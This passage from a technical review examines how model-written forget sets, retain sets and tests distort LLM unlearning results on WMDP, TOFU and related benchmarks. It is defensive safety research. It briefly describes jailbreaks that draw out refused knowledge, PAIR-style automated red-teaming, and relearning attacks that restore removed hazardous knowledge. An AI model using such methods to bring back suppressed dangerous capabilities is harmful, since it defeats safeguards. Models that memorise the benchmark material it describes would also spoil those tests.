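# Leakage from Model-Written Data in the Removal and Testing of AI Capabilities

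## How model-written data enters capability removal and testing

Capability removal means changing an AI model so that it loses specific knowledge or a specific skill but keeps its other abilities. Capability testing, in this setting, means checking whether the knowledge or skill is really gone. Both require a lot of text: examples of what to remove, examples of what to keep, and prompts that would expose the unwanted capability if it remained. Human experts used to collect or write most of this text, but developers now often use a capable language model instead. The text that model writes depends on its knowledge, gaps in knowledge, phrasing habits and preferences, and any of these can change the result of the removal or the test.

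The *generator* is the model that writes the data. The *target model* is the model that is meant to lose a capability or that takes the test. *Leakage* is any effect of the generator's knowledge, gaps, habits or preferences on the outcome of a removal or a test. Because leakage is a causal effect, showing it requires running the same procedure on data from a different writer, with nothing else changed, and checking whether the outcome changes.

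### Why developers remove capabilities

The usual candidates for removal are knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and copyrighted text that a model can recite. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds the ability to generate photorealistic nude images of people.

Most developers rely first on refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) explain in *The WMDP Benchmark* that this may not be enough, because a model that refuses still has the knowledge, and a jailbreak (a prompt crafted to get around the refusal) can bring it out. A developer could instead filter dangerous text out of the pretraining data, the huge corpus from which a model first learns, but that means training again from the start, and anyone able to fine-tune the finished model can put the information back.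 *Unlearning* changes a trained model so that it no longer has certain knowledge or skills. It takes less computation than retraining from the start, and if it works, a jailbreak can't bring out the removed knowledge.

Removing scientific knowledge from a model can also hinder defenders, since much of that knowledge serves them as well as attackers. Li and colleagues therefore suggest giving ordinary users the unlearned model and vetted researchers the original. They concede that their method does not stop people who have a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from teaching it the knowledge again. That is a serious gap for open-weight models, which anyone can download. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), there is still no clear way to estimate rigorously how badly a model could behave after realistic tampering.

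### Forget sets, retain sets and distillation

*From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du et al., 2026) gives the standard definition of the goal of unlearning. Let $D$ be the training corpus, $D_f$ the part to forget, and $D_r$ everything else, and let $M = A(D)$ be the original model, produced by training algorithm $A$. The ideal outcome is $M_r = A(D_r)$, the model that $A$ would have produced without $D_f$. An unlearning procedure $U$ starts from $M$ and is meant to approximate $M_r$ with a fraction of the computation needed to retrain.

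This definition is hard to apply to a broad topic. Researchers rarely have the full training corpus, and nobody has a list of every passage from which a model learned virology. Xu and colleagues point out that even a complete list would be insufficient, because a paraphrase carries the same information as the original. Developers therefore use substitute examples. The *forget set* contains examples of what an unlearning method should remove, and the *retain set* contains examples of what it should preserve. The target need not have been trained on either set, so a generator can write them.

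Most methods then fine-tune the target on both sets at once. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, give the general objective as a sum of two losses; with the weight $\alpha$ that Li and colleagues put on the second, it reads

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\big[\ell_{\text{forget}}(x;\theta)\big] \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\big[\ell_{\text{retain}}(x;\theta)\big]$$

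Here $\theta$ stands for the target's weights, $x$ for one piece of text, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over a set. $D_f$ and $D_r$ now refer to the stand-ins. The forget loss $\ell_{\text{forget}}$ is low when the target handles a forget text badly. The retain loss $\ell_{\text{retain}}$ is low when the target still handles a retain text well, and $\alpha$ sets how much the retain loss counts. Neither term defines the topic, so the procedure learns where "biosecurity" begins and ends only from the two sets.

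*Distillation* is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can train on sampled tokens, which are the text the teacher wrote, or on next-token probabilities, which are the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word-piece at each position. The teacher and student may share a base model, the pretrained model that developers fine-tune into a finished one. Developers use distillation deliberately, but it also happens whenever a target learns to predict text that a generator wrote. Whether unlearning involves distillation depends on the losses. If the retain loss is the ordinary one for predicting text, a target with a model-written retain set is in effect the generator's student. Some methods only train the target to preserve its old internal state on the retain text, which exposes it much less to the generator's influence. On the forget set,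 training usually pushes the target away from the text, so any influence from the generator there has to come from something other than imitation.

### The WMDP benchmark and three unlearning methods

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, is a public set of 3,668 four-choice questions written by specialists. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) counts roughly 1,270 on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. So that Li and colleagues could publish them, the questions cover precursors and neighbours of dangerous knowledge rather than the most dangerous knowledge, so the score is an imperfect proxy. Guessing scores 25%, and an unlearning method succeeds if it brings the model's score on the targeted questions close to 25% while scores on general tests such as MMLU, a broad exam in academic subjects, hold steady.

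Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published with the benchmark, changes a model's activations, the internal values it computes as it processes text. On forget text, RMU pushes the activations at one layer towards $c \cdot \mathbf{u}$, where $\mathbf{u}$ is a fixed random direction and $c$ is a constant that scales the activations up, so that later layers cannot easily use them. On retain text, it penalises drift from the original model's activations.

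*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced representation rerouting (RR) to interrupt harmful output in general, and other researchers have since used it to unlearn particular topics. RR trains the target model until its activations on harmful text are at right angles to the original model's. Unlike RMU, it needs no random direction, but the retain half of the method is much the same.

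Erasure of language memory (ELM), from Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, acts on next-token probabilities instead. The original model reads each forget text after a prefix that presents the writer as an expert in the topic, and again after one that presents a novice; the edited model then learns to match

$$P_{\text{erased}}(x_t) \;\propto\; P(x_t)\left(\frac{P(x_t \mid \text{novice})}{P(x_t \mid \text{expert})}\right)^{\eta}$$

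where every probability for the next token $x_t$ also depends on the text before it, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the edit. Words that an expert would be likelier to write than a novice lose probability.

### Why models took over the writing

WMDP is an example of expert curation. Li and colleagues had academics and consultants write threat models, which describe how an attacker might proceed, and then write questions based on them. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Other specialists screened the biology and chemistry questions for sensitive content, and lawyers assessed the whole set against US export controls. The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop.

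Zhu and colleagues cite WMDP when they write that curating a forget set may cost "hundreds of thousands of dollars", but the published figure is for the test questions. The forget sets came from a collection of PubMed papers for biology and a filtered crawl of GitHub for cybersecurity, and were probably much cheaper. The argument about scale is stronger. Curators have to choose sources, subfields and filters for every new topic, and a recipe that suits virology is little help with the next request, while a generator needs only the topic's name.

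### From a request to a final test

Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) observe in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* that most research starts with the forget set already in hand. A developer asked to "remove topic X" has to build that set first, which is hard even for a single song, and a topic like virology is far more diffuse. They searched one training corpus for the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" and found matching passages in at least 147 documents. Copies and echoes of the song also appeared in a Python file and a restaurant review. A developer who deleted only the official lyrics page would miss most of this material.

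Model-written data is most likely to enter first through the forget set. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, write textbook chapters on the topic to be removed. Zou and colleagues generated their harmful examples with a model they describe only as "an uncensored LLM", then dropped any sample whose wording overlapped too much with HarmBench, the set of harmful requests they planned to test on. Xu and colleagues argue that text from a stronger outside model may not match the target model's knowledge, so they had the target write its own forget set. Because direct questions do not elicit all of a model's knowledge, they also used jailbreak prompts and searched for question-answer pairs to which the target assigns suspiciously high probability, a sign of memorised text. They still used another model, GPT-5, to write the prompt templates.

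The usual retain set, WikiText, consists of Wikipedia articles written by people. Li and colleagues had first gathered retain texts on biology and computing, but RMU worked better with text that had little in common with the forget set, because closely related text could reteach the model what the procedure was removing. Model-written "harmless" text near topic X carries the same risk. For developers without access to the original data, *GUARD* (2025) has GPT-4 write a synthetic retain set, which the method uses only to score the forget examples. It excludes the names of authors in the forget set and measures how close the synthetic text comes to the forget set in meaning. Checks like these and the HarmBench filter look for shared content and were not designed to catch a habit of phrasing or a preference.

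A model can also write some of its own training data during unlearning. ELM's main loss can leave smaller models incoherent on the erased topic, so Gandikota and colleagues sample text from the altered probabilities and train the model on it.

The developer then checks the edited model. Models often write the red-team prompts, which are meant to elicit behavior the edit should have removed. In PAIR, one of the attacks that Zou and colleagues ran, one language model writes and revises prompts against another. A model may also write the final test. To find out whether a model that had stopped reciting a song could still answer factual questions about it, Jha and colleagues had one of Google's Gemini models extract facts from the songs and books, which produced 12,088 question-answer pairs. Another model often judges whether an answer is harmful or correct. A careful developer also runs a relearning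 test, which trains the unlearned model further to see how quickly the removed knowledge returns, and a model may write the text for that training too.

So several models can influence one project. When Zou and colleagues extended their method to AI agents that call software functions, an unnamed language model wrote the harmful requests, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced the functions' outputs, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the results. Tracing an oddity in the edited model back to its source requires *provenance*, the record of which model, version, prompt and filters produced each piece of data.

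Leakage can enter at any of these points, and it takes five main forms:

- Knowledge or traits pass from the generator into the target, sometimes through text whose content has nothing to do with the trait (researchers call this subliminal learning).
- The generator's gaps leave things unremoved, because the forget loss acts only on what the generator thought to write down.
- The intervention learns the generator's style instead of the topic, so that the target stumbles over textbook prose, say, and still answers the same question when someone asks it casually.
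- The test favours relatives of its author, because models from one family tend to share knowledge, phrasing and ideas of what a good answer looks like.
- The test teaches what it was meant to detect, for instance when a question gives away part of its own answer or when a description of bad behaviour ends up in training data.

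## Forget sets written as textbooks by GPT-4o-mini

Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write textbooks and compared them with forget sets that people had collected, to see whether a model could replace expert curators.

### From a topic's name to 20,000 sentences

The system prompt casts GPT-4o-mini as a scholar with more than 20 years of experience in the topic. Three steps follow:

1. The model names ten subdomains of the topic.
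2. For each subdomain it writes 20 bullet points for each of four audiences: elementary school, high school, undergraduate and PhD. That makes 800 bullet points.
3. For each bullet point it writes five textbook chapters, or 4,000 in all.

Zhu and colleagues then split the chapters into sentences and kept the 20,000 longest. No person checked whether the ten subdomains cover the topic or whether the sentences are true, so GPT-4o-mini's output determines what counts as "biosecurity".

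The published samples are a little worrying because they include material that no developer would ask to have removed. One biosecurity excerpt recommends involving indigenous peoples in governance, and another, apparently for young readers, describes tea drinking in Asian cultures. A cybersecurity excerpt compares computer logs to diaries. A handful of excerpts can't show how common such text is, but they do show that a textbook on a dangerous subject can include passages that have little to do with the danger.

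### Textbook and expert data compared

Zhu and colleagues used RMU, RR and ELM to unlearn biosecurity, cybersecurity and the Harry Potter novels in two small open-weight models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. WikiText was always the retain set. They tested the two hazardous topics with WMDP, a benchmark whose questions were written by human specialists, so the test could not favour GPT-4o-mini's phrasing.

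The textbook was compared with several other forget sets. For the hazardous topics, the expert sets were the PubMed papers and GitHub passages released with WMDP. For Harry Potter, excerpts from the novels were used instead. A "keyword" set consisted of short facts that GPT-4o-mini listed about each topic. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the textbook, so any difference between the two comes from the prompting. A "filter" set held existing documents on a much broader subject, such as biology or computer science. The cybersecurity comparison also included CTFTime, a collection of write-ups from hacking contests.

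To combine forgetting and retention in one number, Zhu and colleagues define the unlearning utility as

$$\mathcal{U} = -0.5\,S_f + 0.5\,S_r$$

where $S_f$ is the percentage change in accuracy on the topic's test and $S_r$ is the average percentage change on three general tests: MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics) and TriviaQA (general knowledge). Take RMU on Mistral with the expert biosecurity set. Accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell from 0.675 to 0.309, a change of −54.2%, and general scores fell by 5.2%, so the utility is 27.1 − 2.6 = 24.5. Since guessing scores 0.25, a perfect result on Mistral would be only about 31 for biosecurity and 20 for cybersecurity.

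The biosecurity results were mixed. Mistral started at 0.675 and Llama 3 at 0.710.

| Target and method | Accuracy after expert set | Accuracy after textbook | Utility, expert set | Utility, textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, RMU | 0.309 | 0.309 | 24.5 | 22.4 |
| Mistral, RR | 0.280 | 0.318 | 29.4 | 21.5 |
| Mistral, ELM | 0.323 | 0.340 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3, RMU | 0.278 | 0.492 | 28.4 | 15.5 |
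| Llama 3, RR | 0.292 | 0.377 | 26.3 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3, ELM | 0.567 | 0.450 | 7.4 | 12.6 |

RMU removed as much from Mistral with the textbook as with the expert set. On Llama 3, RMU with the textbook left the model answering almost half the questions correctly, while the expert set brought it close to guessing. The textbook had higher utility than the expert set in only one of the six settings, and the expert set had done badly in that setting.

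The textbook set did better on cybersecurity, where its utility was within one point of the expert set's in four of six settings and 3.7 points behind in another. In the sixth, RR on Mistral, it was 18 points ahead because the expert set had cut the model's score on GSM8K, an arithmetic test, from 0.502 to 0.037. CTFTime did similar damage with RMU. The crude keyword set beat the textbook set in two of the six cybersecurity settings, but on biosecurity it removed nothing with RMU on Llama 3.

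For Harry Potter, unlearning with the textbook gave higher utility than unlearning with the novels in every setting. With RMU on Llama 3, excerpts from the novels cut the GSM8K score from 0.753 to 0.206, while the textbook cut it only to 0.733 and removed more knowledge of the books. This is probably because a novel is mostly ordinary English narrative, so unlearning it also damages the model's general use of language, whereas a textbook chapter about Hogwarts is dense with names and facts.

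Small differences in these results deserve little weight. For RMU, Zhu and colleagues tried 72 combinations of settings and seeds per forget set and averaged the three with the best utility. They calculated utility partly from accuracy on the same WMDP questions they reported, which makes every forget set look better than it should. Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. For the textbook with RMU on Mistral, the three general scores imply an average loss of about 4%, but the paper reports 9.4%. For Harry Potter with ELM on Llama 3, the textbook and the excerpts have identical test scores but different utilities.

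### Whether more varied text removes more

The subdomains, audiences and bullet points are meant to vary the text. To test whether they help, Zhu and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured repetition with Self-BLEU, a score that rises as the texts in a set share more of their word sequences. For biosecurity, Self-BLEU rose from 0.758 with the full pipeline to 0.930 with none of the intermediate steps, and average utility fell from 17.8 to 14.2. Utility fell more for Harry Potter, from 28.1 to 21.7. For cybersecurity, utility barely changed, though several of those settings were already close to the best possible score.

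The results differed by unlearning method. On biosecurity, RMU did better with the repetitive text. Utility rose from 22.4 to 26.8 on Mistral, where accuracy fell to 0.251, which is chance level, and from 15.5 to 20.3 on Llama 3. With RR on Llama 3, utility fell from 21.4 to 5.0. Without that setting, the full pipeline's average advantage on biosecurity shrinks from 3.7 points to 1.1. The evidence that variety helps is therefore weaker than the averages suggest, and it depends heavily on the method.

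### The same recipe with a different writer

The study's best evidence of leakage comes from an experiment in which Zhu and colleagues had Mistral and Llama 3 write textbooks using the same recipe as GPT-4o-mini. They then used RR to unlearn each target with each of the three versions.

| Writer of the biosecurity textbook | Mistral's accuracy afterwards | Llama 3's accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
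| GPT-4o-mini | 0.318 | 0.377 |
| Mistral | 0.272 | 0.447 |
| Llama 3 | 0.494 | 0.531 |

The choice of which model wrote the textbook made a large difference, but a model's own textbook wasn't always the best for it. Mistral lost more from its own textbook than from GPT-4o-mini's, with a utility of 28.9 against 21.5. Llama 3's textbook was the worst of the three for both models, and its utility for Llama 3 itself was 12.7, against 21.4 for GPT-4o-mini's. The simplest explanation is that Llama 3 writes a poor biosecurity textbook whatever the target model. Zhu and colleagues don't investigate why. Limited knowledge could explain it, as could safety training that makes the model vague about dangerous biology.

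On Harry Potter, the choice of writer model made little difference, and all six utilities were between 32 and 34.1. All three models presumably have good knowledge of the books. The experiment tested one unlearning method and used one textbook per writer and topic, so it can't separate consistent differences between writers from chance variation between drafts.

### When the generator and the target know different things

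A mismatch between what the target has learned and what the generator's textbook covers can do harm in two ways. Suppose a topic consists of 100 facts. The target has learned 60 of them and the textbook covers 70, with 45 in common. Unlearning on the textbook then misses 15 facts that the target has learned, which leaves that dangerous knowledge in place. It also tries to remove 25 facts that the target never learned, which seems harmless because the target has nothing to forget.

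They turn out to be harmful too. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, call the two problems under-unlearning and out-of-knowledge unlearning, and they built an experiment in which they could measure both. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on facts about invented authors from TOFU, a standard unlearning benchmark, so they knew exactly what the model had been taught. For each of 20 authors they set aside three groups of five question-answer pairs:

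- taught to the model and included in the forget set;
- taught to the model but omitted from the forget set;
- never taught, but included in the forget set in one version of the experiment.

They unlearned with gradient ascent, the simplest method, which changes the weights in whatever direction most increases the model's loss on the forget set. Let $g_F$ be the gradient of the average loss on the forget set $F$, and $\eta$ the step size. One step changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta + \eta\, g_F$. To a first approximation, the loss on any other set of data $D$ then changes by

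$$\Delta \mathcal{L}(D) \approx \eta\,\langle g_F, g_D\rangle$$

The inner product on the right is large and positive when the two gradients point the same way, in which case unlearning $F$ also harms performance on $D$. Now divide $F$ into known facts $K$ and never-seen facts $N$, and let $R$ be the knowledge the model should keep:

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}(R) \approx \eta\,\frac{|K|}{|F|}\langle g_K, g_R\rangle + \eta\,\frac{|N|}{|F|}\langle g_N, g_R\rangle$$

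The first term is the damage from removing facts the model had memorised, and the second is the damage from trying to remove facts it never saw, which removes no knowledge. Kim and colleagues calculated both inner products throughout unlearning and found that the second was much larger. They explain that a memorised fact has a gradient specific to that fact, while a never-seen fact has no memory for the gradient to act on, so its gradient overlaps with everything else the model does.

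The scores agree with the gradients. Before unlearning, the model gave the correct answer to any taught question a probability of about 0.995. After 60 steps, the probabilities were:

| Facts tested | Forget set of known facts only | Never-seen facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Taught, in the forget set | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Taught, omitted from the forget set | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Taught, about other authors (to be kept) | 0.658 | 0.412 |

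Adding the never-seen facts hardly improved the intended forgetting and made the model lose much of what it should have kept. The model lost the omitted facts at about the same rate as facts about unrelated authors, so forgetting five facts about a person did not spread to five other facts about the same person.

Kim and colleagues then examined three realistic forget sets, which models had written without access to the original facts. In the worst set, 91% of the items were outside what the target had been taught, and unlearning raised the loss on retained facts by 3.53 from a starting value of 0.45. In the other two, the shares were 68% and 54%, and the loss rose by 0.31 and 0.11. This ordering fits the theory, but there are only three sets, and they also differ in size and style. Kim and colleagues made the 54% set with their own method, in which the target lists what it remembers about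 a person, GPT-4o turns the list into questions, and a filter drops answers that the target doesn't give consistently. Even that set covered only 38% of the taught facts under a strict matching rule, compared with 75% in the invented example above. The true coverage is probably higher, because the rule didn't count a long answer as covered when several short questions covered it together.

Kim and colleagues also found that matching the forget set exactly to the target's knowledge did not make unlearning selective, which complicates their paper's argument. When they used the exact facts the model had been taught as the forget set, gradient ascent cut the probability of correct answers about other authors from 0.989 to 0.331. Their imperfect self-written set left that probability at 0.621, though it also produced somewhat less forgetting. Adding a retain loss when training on the exact facts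 raised the probability from 0.331 to 0.843.

It is also unclear how much of this applies to the WMDP experiments. Kim and colleagues tested gradient ascent and three other methods that act on the model's answers, but not RMU, RR or ELM. RMU, for instance, pushes activations towards a fixed target, so an unfamiliar sentence may do more or less harm under RMU than under gradient ascent.

### Letting the target write its own forget set

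The obvious way to fix a mismatch between the generator and the target model is to have the target write the forget set. *Reveal and Release* (2025) describes an early version of this approach, which searches for instructions that make the target write varied text relevant to the topic. The method needs a way to score relevance, such as a separate model that rates toxicity, so an outside model can still influence what goes into the set.

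Xu and colleagues propose BiForget, a method in which the target model lists important points in a topic and then answers questions about them until new answers add little variety. Adversarial prompts then add to the forget set.

Xu and colleagues support the method with a mathematical argument. Let $p_f$ be the distribution of the ideal forget data, which nobody can observe, and $q$ the distribution of some generator's text. Write $g_f$ for the average gradient on the ideal data and $g(q)$ for the average gradient on the generator's text. Assume that similar texts have similar gradients, so that the difference between two gradients is never more than $L$ times the distance between the texts. Then

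$$\lVert g(q) - g_f \rVert \;\le\; L\, W_1(q, p_f)$$

Here $W_1$ is the 1-Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that text would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The bound means that a generator whose text is close to the ideal forget data will push the target's weights in nearly the right direction.

This much is standard mathematics. The case for self-written data depends on a further inequality,

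$$W_1(q_{\text{target}}, p_f) \;\le\; W_1(q_{\text{other}}, p_f)$$

which puts the target's own text at least as close to the ideal data as another model's. Xu and colleagues argue for this but do not prove it. Their reason is that the target learned from the very corpus that contains the ideal forget data, and the other model did not. That is plausible, but it could easily fail. Fine-tuning may have made the target reluctant to write about the topic, or it may know the topic so poorly that it makes things up. The Llama 3 textbook looks like a failure of this kind.

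There is also a logical gap. Xu and colleagues conclude from the two inequalities that the target's text gives a more accurate gradient than the other model's, but a smaller upper limit on an error does not guarantee a smaller error.

They tested the idea directly on Harry Potter. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-14B and the target model each write a forget set, then measured how far the centre of each set lay from the topic's keyword on a two-dimensional map of meaning. The target's text was closest, at 14.9, compared with 18.0 for Llama 3 and 19.7 for Qwen. But the target's figure had a standard deviation of 2.8 across random seeds, so its lead over Llama 3 is about the size of the noise. They also did not report unlearning results for the three sets, which are what the theory is about. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) does report that, under identical training, a model's own text produced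 stronger forgetting than text from Wikipedia or from the Pile, a large mixed corpus. This supports using self-written data over general human text, but it leaves open whether another model's text would have worked as well.

BiForget did very well in full unlearning runs on biosecurity. Xu and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and say they followed Zhu and colleagues' settings, so the two papers' results should agree where they overlap. The table gives the percent accuracy on the WMDP biology questions after unlearning.

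| Method and forget set | Zhu and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, expert set | 27.8 | 28.4 |
| RMU, textbook | 49.2 | 33.0 |
| RMU, BiForget | not tested | 26.5 |
| ELM, expert set | 56.7 | 32.2 |
| ELM, textbook | 45.0 | 60.2 |
| ELM, BiForget | not tested | 29.3 |

BiForget has the lowest accuracy with both methods, and with RMU it lowers the model's MMLU score by only about one point. But the papers disagree about the textbook. With ELM, it does better than the expert set in one paper and much worse in the other. With RMU, Xu and colleagues got much more forgetting from the textbook than the original study did, but MMLU fell to 45.0%, compared with 59.7% in the original. The two teams may have stopped at different points in the trade-off between forgetting and damage to the model. Changing the laboratory moved some scores by more than 20 points, as much as most changes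 of writer did. BiForget's lead would be more convincing if another group had reproduced it.

Self-written data worked less well for cybersecurity. The expert set removed more than BiForget with all three methods that Xu and colleagues tried, and the GPT-4o-mini textbook also did so with RMU. They attribute this to the target model's weak knowledge of the subject, since it answered only 47% of the cybersecurity questions correctly before unlearning. A model with partial knowledge of a topic writes poor forget data about it, but what it does know may still be dangerous.

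### Forget sets found in real corpora

Jha and colleagues' benchmark, CleanSlate, uses a forget set that no generator wrote, so it can help show whether the generator is to blame for all of these failures. The benchmark starts from a request to stop a model from reciting 50 particular songs or books. A search tool then finds matching passages in a training corpus, either by ranking documents on shared words or by looking for exact matches.

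A passage counts as extractable if the model, given 100 characters, assigns a probability of at least 0.001 to the exact next 100. A selective method would make the requested works unextractable and leave other songs and books alone. With the unlearning method SimNPO, the retrieved forget sets removed about 21% of the extractable passages in the requested works, averaged over six models, and between 23% and 26% of those in works that nobody had asked to remove. One of the two corpora contained some model-written text, including reasoning traces from Gemini, but the other, a set of web pages, gave nearly the same result.

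Poor searching was only part of the problem. When Jha and colleagues skipped the search and used the test passages themselves as the forget set, unlearning removed 99.4% of the requested passages but also 86.3% of the others, and scores on general tests fell by 5.5 points on average. They suspect that works share too much language for some to be removed without damaging others. Songs, which reuse choruses and stock phrases, suffered more collateral loss than books, though each request contained only one or two books.

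This task is narrower than removing knowledge of virology because it concerns exact wording, but it shows how much a forget set's apparent quality depends on the unlearning method. Jha and colleagues used the same web-retrieved sets with three methods on three of the models. SimNPO removed 10.5% of the requested passages, RMU removed 32.8%, and UNDIAL removed 98.2%, but UNDIAL also removed 83.5% of the passages in other works. Llama 3's score of 0.492 after RMU on the textbook is therefore weak evidence about the quality of GPT-4o-mini's forget set, since RR lowered the same model's score to 0.377 with the same text.

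## TOFU and BLUR, two unlearning benchmarks with model-written text

Unlearning methods are easier to judge when researchers know exactly what the model learned. Nobody knows exactly what virology a pretrained model has learned, so Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used invented knowledge in *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning). GPT-4 made up 200 authors and wrote 20 question-answer pairs about each. The researchers trained a model on all 4,000 pairs and then tried to remove some of them. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for unlearning methods, and the experiment on never-seen facts in the previous section also used it.

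### How TOFU measures forgetting

TOFU has three versions, in which the forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 authors and the retain set covers the rest. Researchers also fine-tune a second copy of the base model on the retain set alone. This reference model is the ideal outcome in the formal definition of unlearning. Producing one for a full pretraining run would be extremely expensive, but TOFU's takes only five passes through a few thousand short texts.

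The main score compares the unlearned model with the reference model. For each forget question $q$, GPT-4 writes a paraphrase $\tilde{a}$ of the correct answer and a set $\mathcal{A}$ of five false answers in the same form. The truth ratio is

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{\hat{a}\in\mathcal{A}} P(\hat{a}\mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}|}}{P(\tilde{a}\mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

where the exponents correct for the length of each answer. A low ratio means that the model finds the correct answer likelier than the false ones. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then looks for the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two models' ratios. Its p-value is the "forget quality", and a value near 1 means that the test can't tell the models apart.

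None of the four simple methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached 0.05 on the two-author version. On the larger versions, the models that scored well had become unusable. Within months, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a score of 0.99 on the two-author version. That version has only 40 questions, so the test is not very sensitive. A model passes the usual 0.05 threshold unless the two curves differ by roughly 30 percentage points somewhere. On the 20-author version, which has 400 questions, the limit is about 10 points.

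### One writer for both splits

Maini and colleagues wanted to keep biases from GPT-4's training out of the invented biographies, but such biases appeared when they first generated 50 authors with a bare prompt. Most of the authors were born between 1970 and 1980, with a very high concentration in 1975, and the book titles repeatedly used "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers". None of the books was self-help. The researchers then fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, gender, genre and parents' jobs in advance, and took title words from a list of real books. Judging by word counts and their own reading, this made the data much more varied.

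These habits matter because GPT-4 wrote both splits. A model trained on 180 of the authors learns facts about them and also how GPT-4 tends to fill in the details of an author's life. It can apply those tendencies to the other 20.

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) measured the same kind of habit while building DUSK, a benchmark of invented professors. With default prompts, GPT-4 gave 2010 as the graduation year in nearly 40% of cases. If someone had split those professors at random into a forget set and a retain set, a model trained on the retain set would have learned that 2010 is the usual answer. It could then have answered 2010 every time and been right about nearly 40% of the professors it had never seen. Jeung and colleagues needed four rounds of prompt changes to even out such attributes.

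Fixing attributes in advance works only for the attributes someone thinks of. Many of TOFU's questions are about details the prompt left open, such as where an author found inspiration or whether the books have been made into films. Other answers can be guessed for reasons that have little to do with GPT-4's habits. For example, the prompt requires every question to include the author's full name, and a name often suggests a nationality and a gender.

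### What the reference model can answer

In *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) counted how often the reference model gives answers it was never trained on. They used Llama 3.1 8B and the 20-author version of TOFU. GPT-4o judged the responses and was told to count one as a leak only if it contained specific information that matched the correct answer, was missing from the question and was unlikely to be a guess. GPT-4o also wrote five indirect versions of each question, which replace the author's name with a description, such as a Taiwanese author known for leadership books.

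| Model | Leakage, direct questions (%) | Leakage, indirect questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all 200 authors | 98.25 | 15.60 |
| Reference model, trained on 180 | 23.75 | 3.60 |
| Full model told that it knows nothing about the topic | 58.50 | 22.35 |
| Full model after RMU | 4.00 | 14.55 |
| Full model with CURE | 2.25 | 4.80 |

CURE is the paper's own method, an added module that checks the model's draft answers and rewrites any that leak.

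The reference model leaked on 95 of the 400 direct questions (23.75%). One of them asks what inspiration Elvin Mammadov, an invented novelist, drew from his home city of Baku. The correct answer mentions the city's rich culture, history and bustling life, and the reference model cited its "rich history, diverse culture, and lively atmosphere". This is a weak example because any model with general knowledge of Baku could write that answer. If GPT-4o counted many answers like it as leaks, 23.75% is too high. A stronger example is a question about whether the invented author Aysha Al-Hashim ever wrote outside a genre called Love Inspired. The forget set says she occasionally wrote historical fiction, and the reference model also answered that she had "occasionally dabbled in historical fiction".

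Kim, Kim and colleagues suggest that the forget and retain examples are so alike that a model can infer some answers. That is plausible, but they did not repeat the test with authors invented by a person or by a different model, so how much of the 23.75% comes from GPT-4's tendencies is unknown. DUSK offers a rough comparison, because its score measures shared wording and its questions ask for things like office numbers and email addresses, which are hard to guess whoever wrote them. After the changes to its prompts, the reference model scored 5.2 out of 100 on questions about the forget set, against 83.8 for the model trained on everything.

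### What guessable answers do to the scores

TOFU's forget quality is fairly robust to this problem because it only measures whether the unlearned model resembles the reference model, and both can guess. But it is a mistake to assume that the reference model's answers reveal nothing. An unlearned model that matched it exactly would still reveal something in 24% of its answers about people it was supposed to have forgotten.

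Treating zero leakage as the goal causes the opposite problem, because it rewards a method for suppressing answers that a model without the knowledge would guess. By that standard, RMU does very well on direct questions, where its 4% leakage is far below the reference model's rate, even though its answers were garbled. On indirect questions, it leaked almost as much as the model that had unlearned nothing. RMU had mostly stopped the model from responding sensibly to the authors' names.

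A fairer measure subtracts what the reference model can guess. If $L_u$, $L_{\text{ref}}$ and $L_{\text{full}}$ are the leakage rates of the unlearned, reference and fully trained models, the share of the learned knowledge that remains accessible is roughly

$$s = \frac{L_u - L_{\text{ref}}}{L_{\text{full}} - L_{\text{ref}}}$$

The direct leakage of the model that was simply told it knows nothing about the topic is 60% of the full model's, but the corrected share is (58.50 − 23.75) / (98.25 − 23.75), or 47%. The formula assumes that the unlearned model can guess whatever the reference model can, which may be false if unlearning has damaged the model.

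### BLUR's relearning test

A model can fail every question after unlearning and still have the knowledge in its weights. A relearning test checks for this by training the model on a small amount of loosely related text. If the model then answers correctly again, unlearning probably did not remove the knowledge.

BLUR, a benchmark from Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), standardises the extra text. It provides text at three levels of closeness to the removed topic for each of three datasets: Harry Potter, WMDP, and RWKU, which covers 200 famous people. None of this text is supposed to contain answers to the test questions.

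- The closest text is about the character Harry Potter for the first dataset, GPT-written text from an earlier relearning study for WMDP, and Claude-written text about films and celebrities for RWKU.
- The middle level, all written by Claude, covers wizards and magic, college biology, and car brands.
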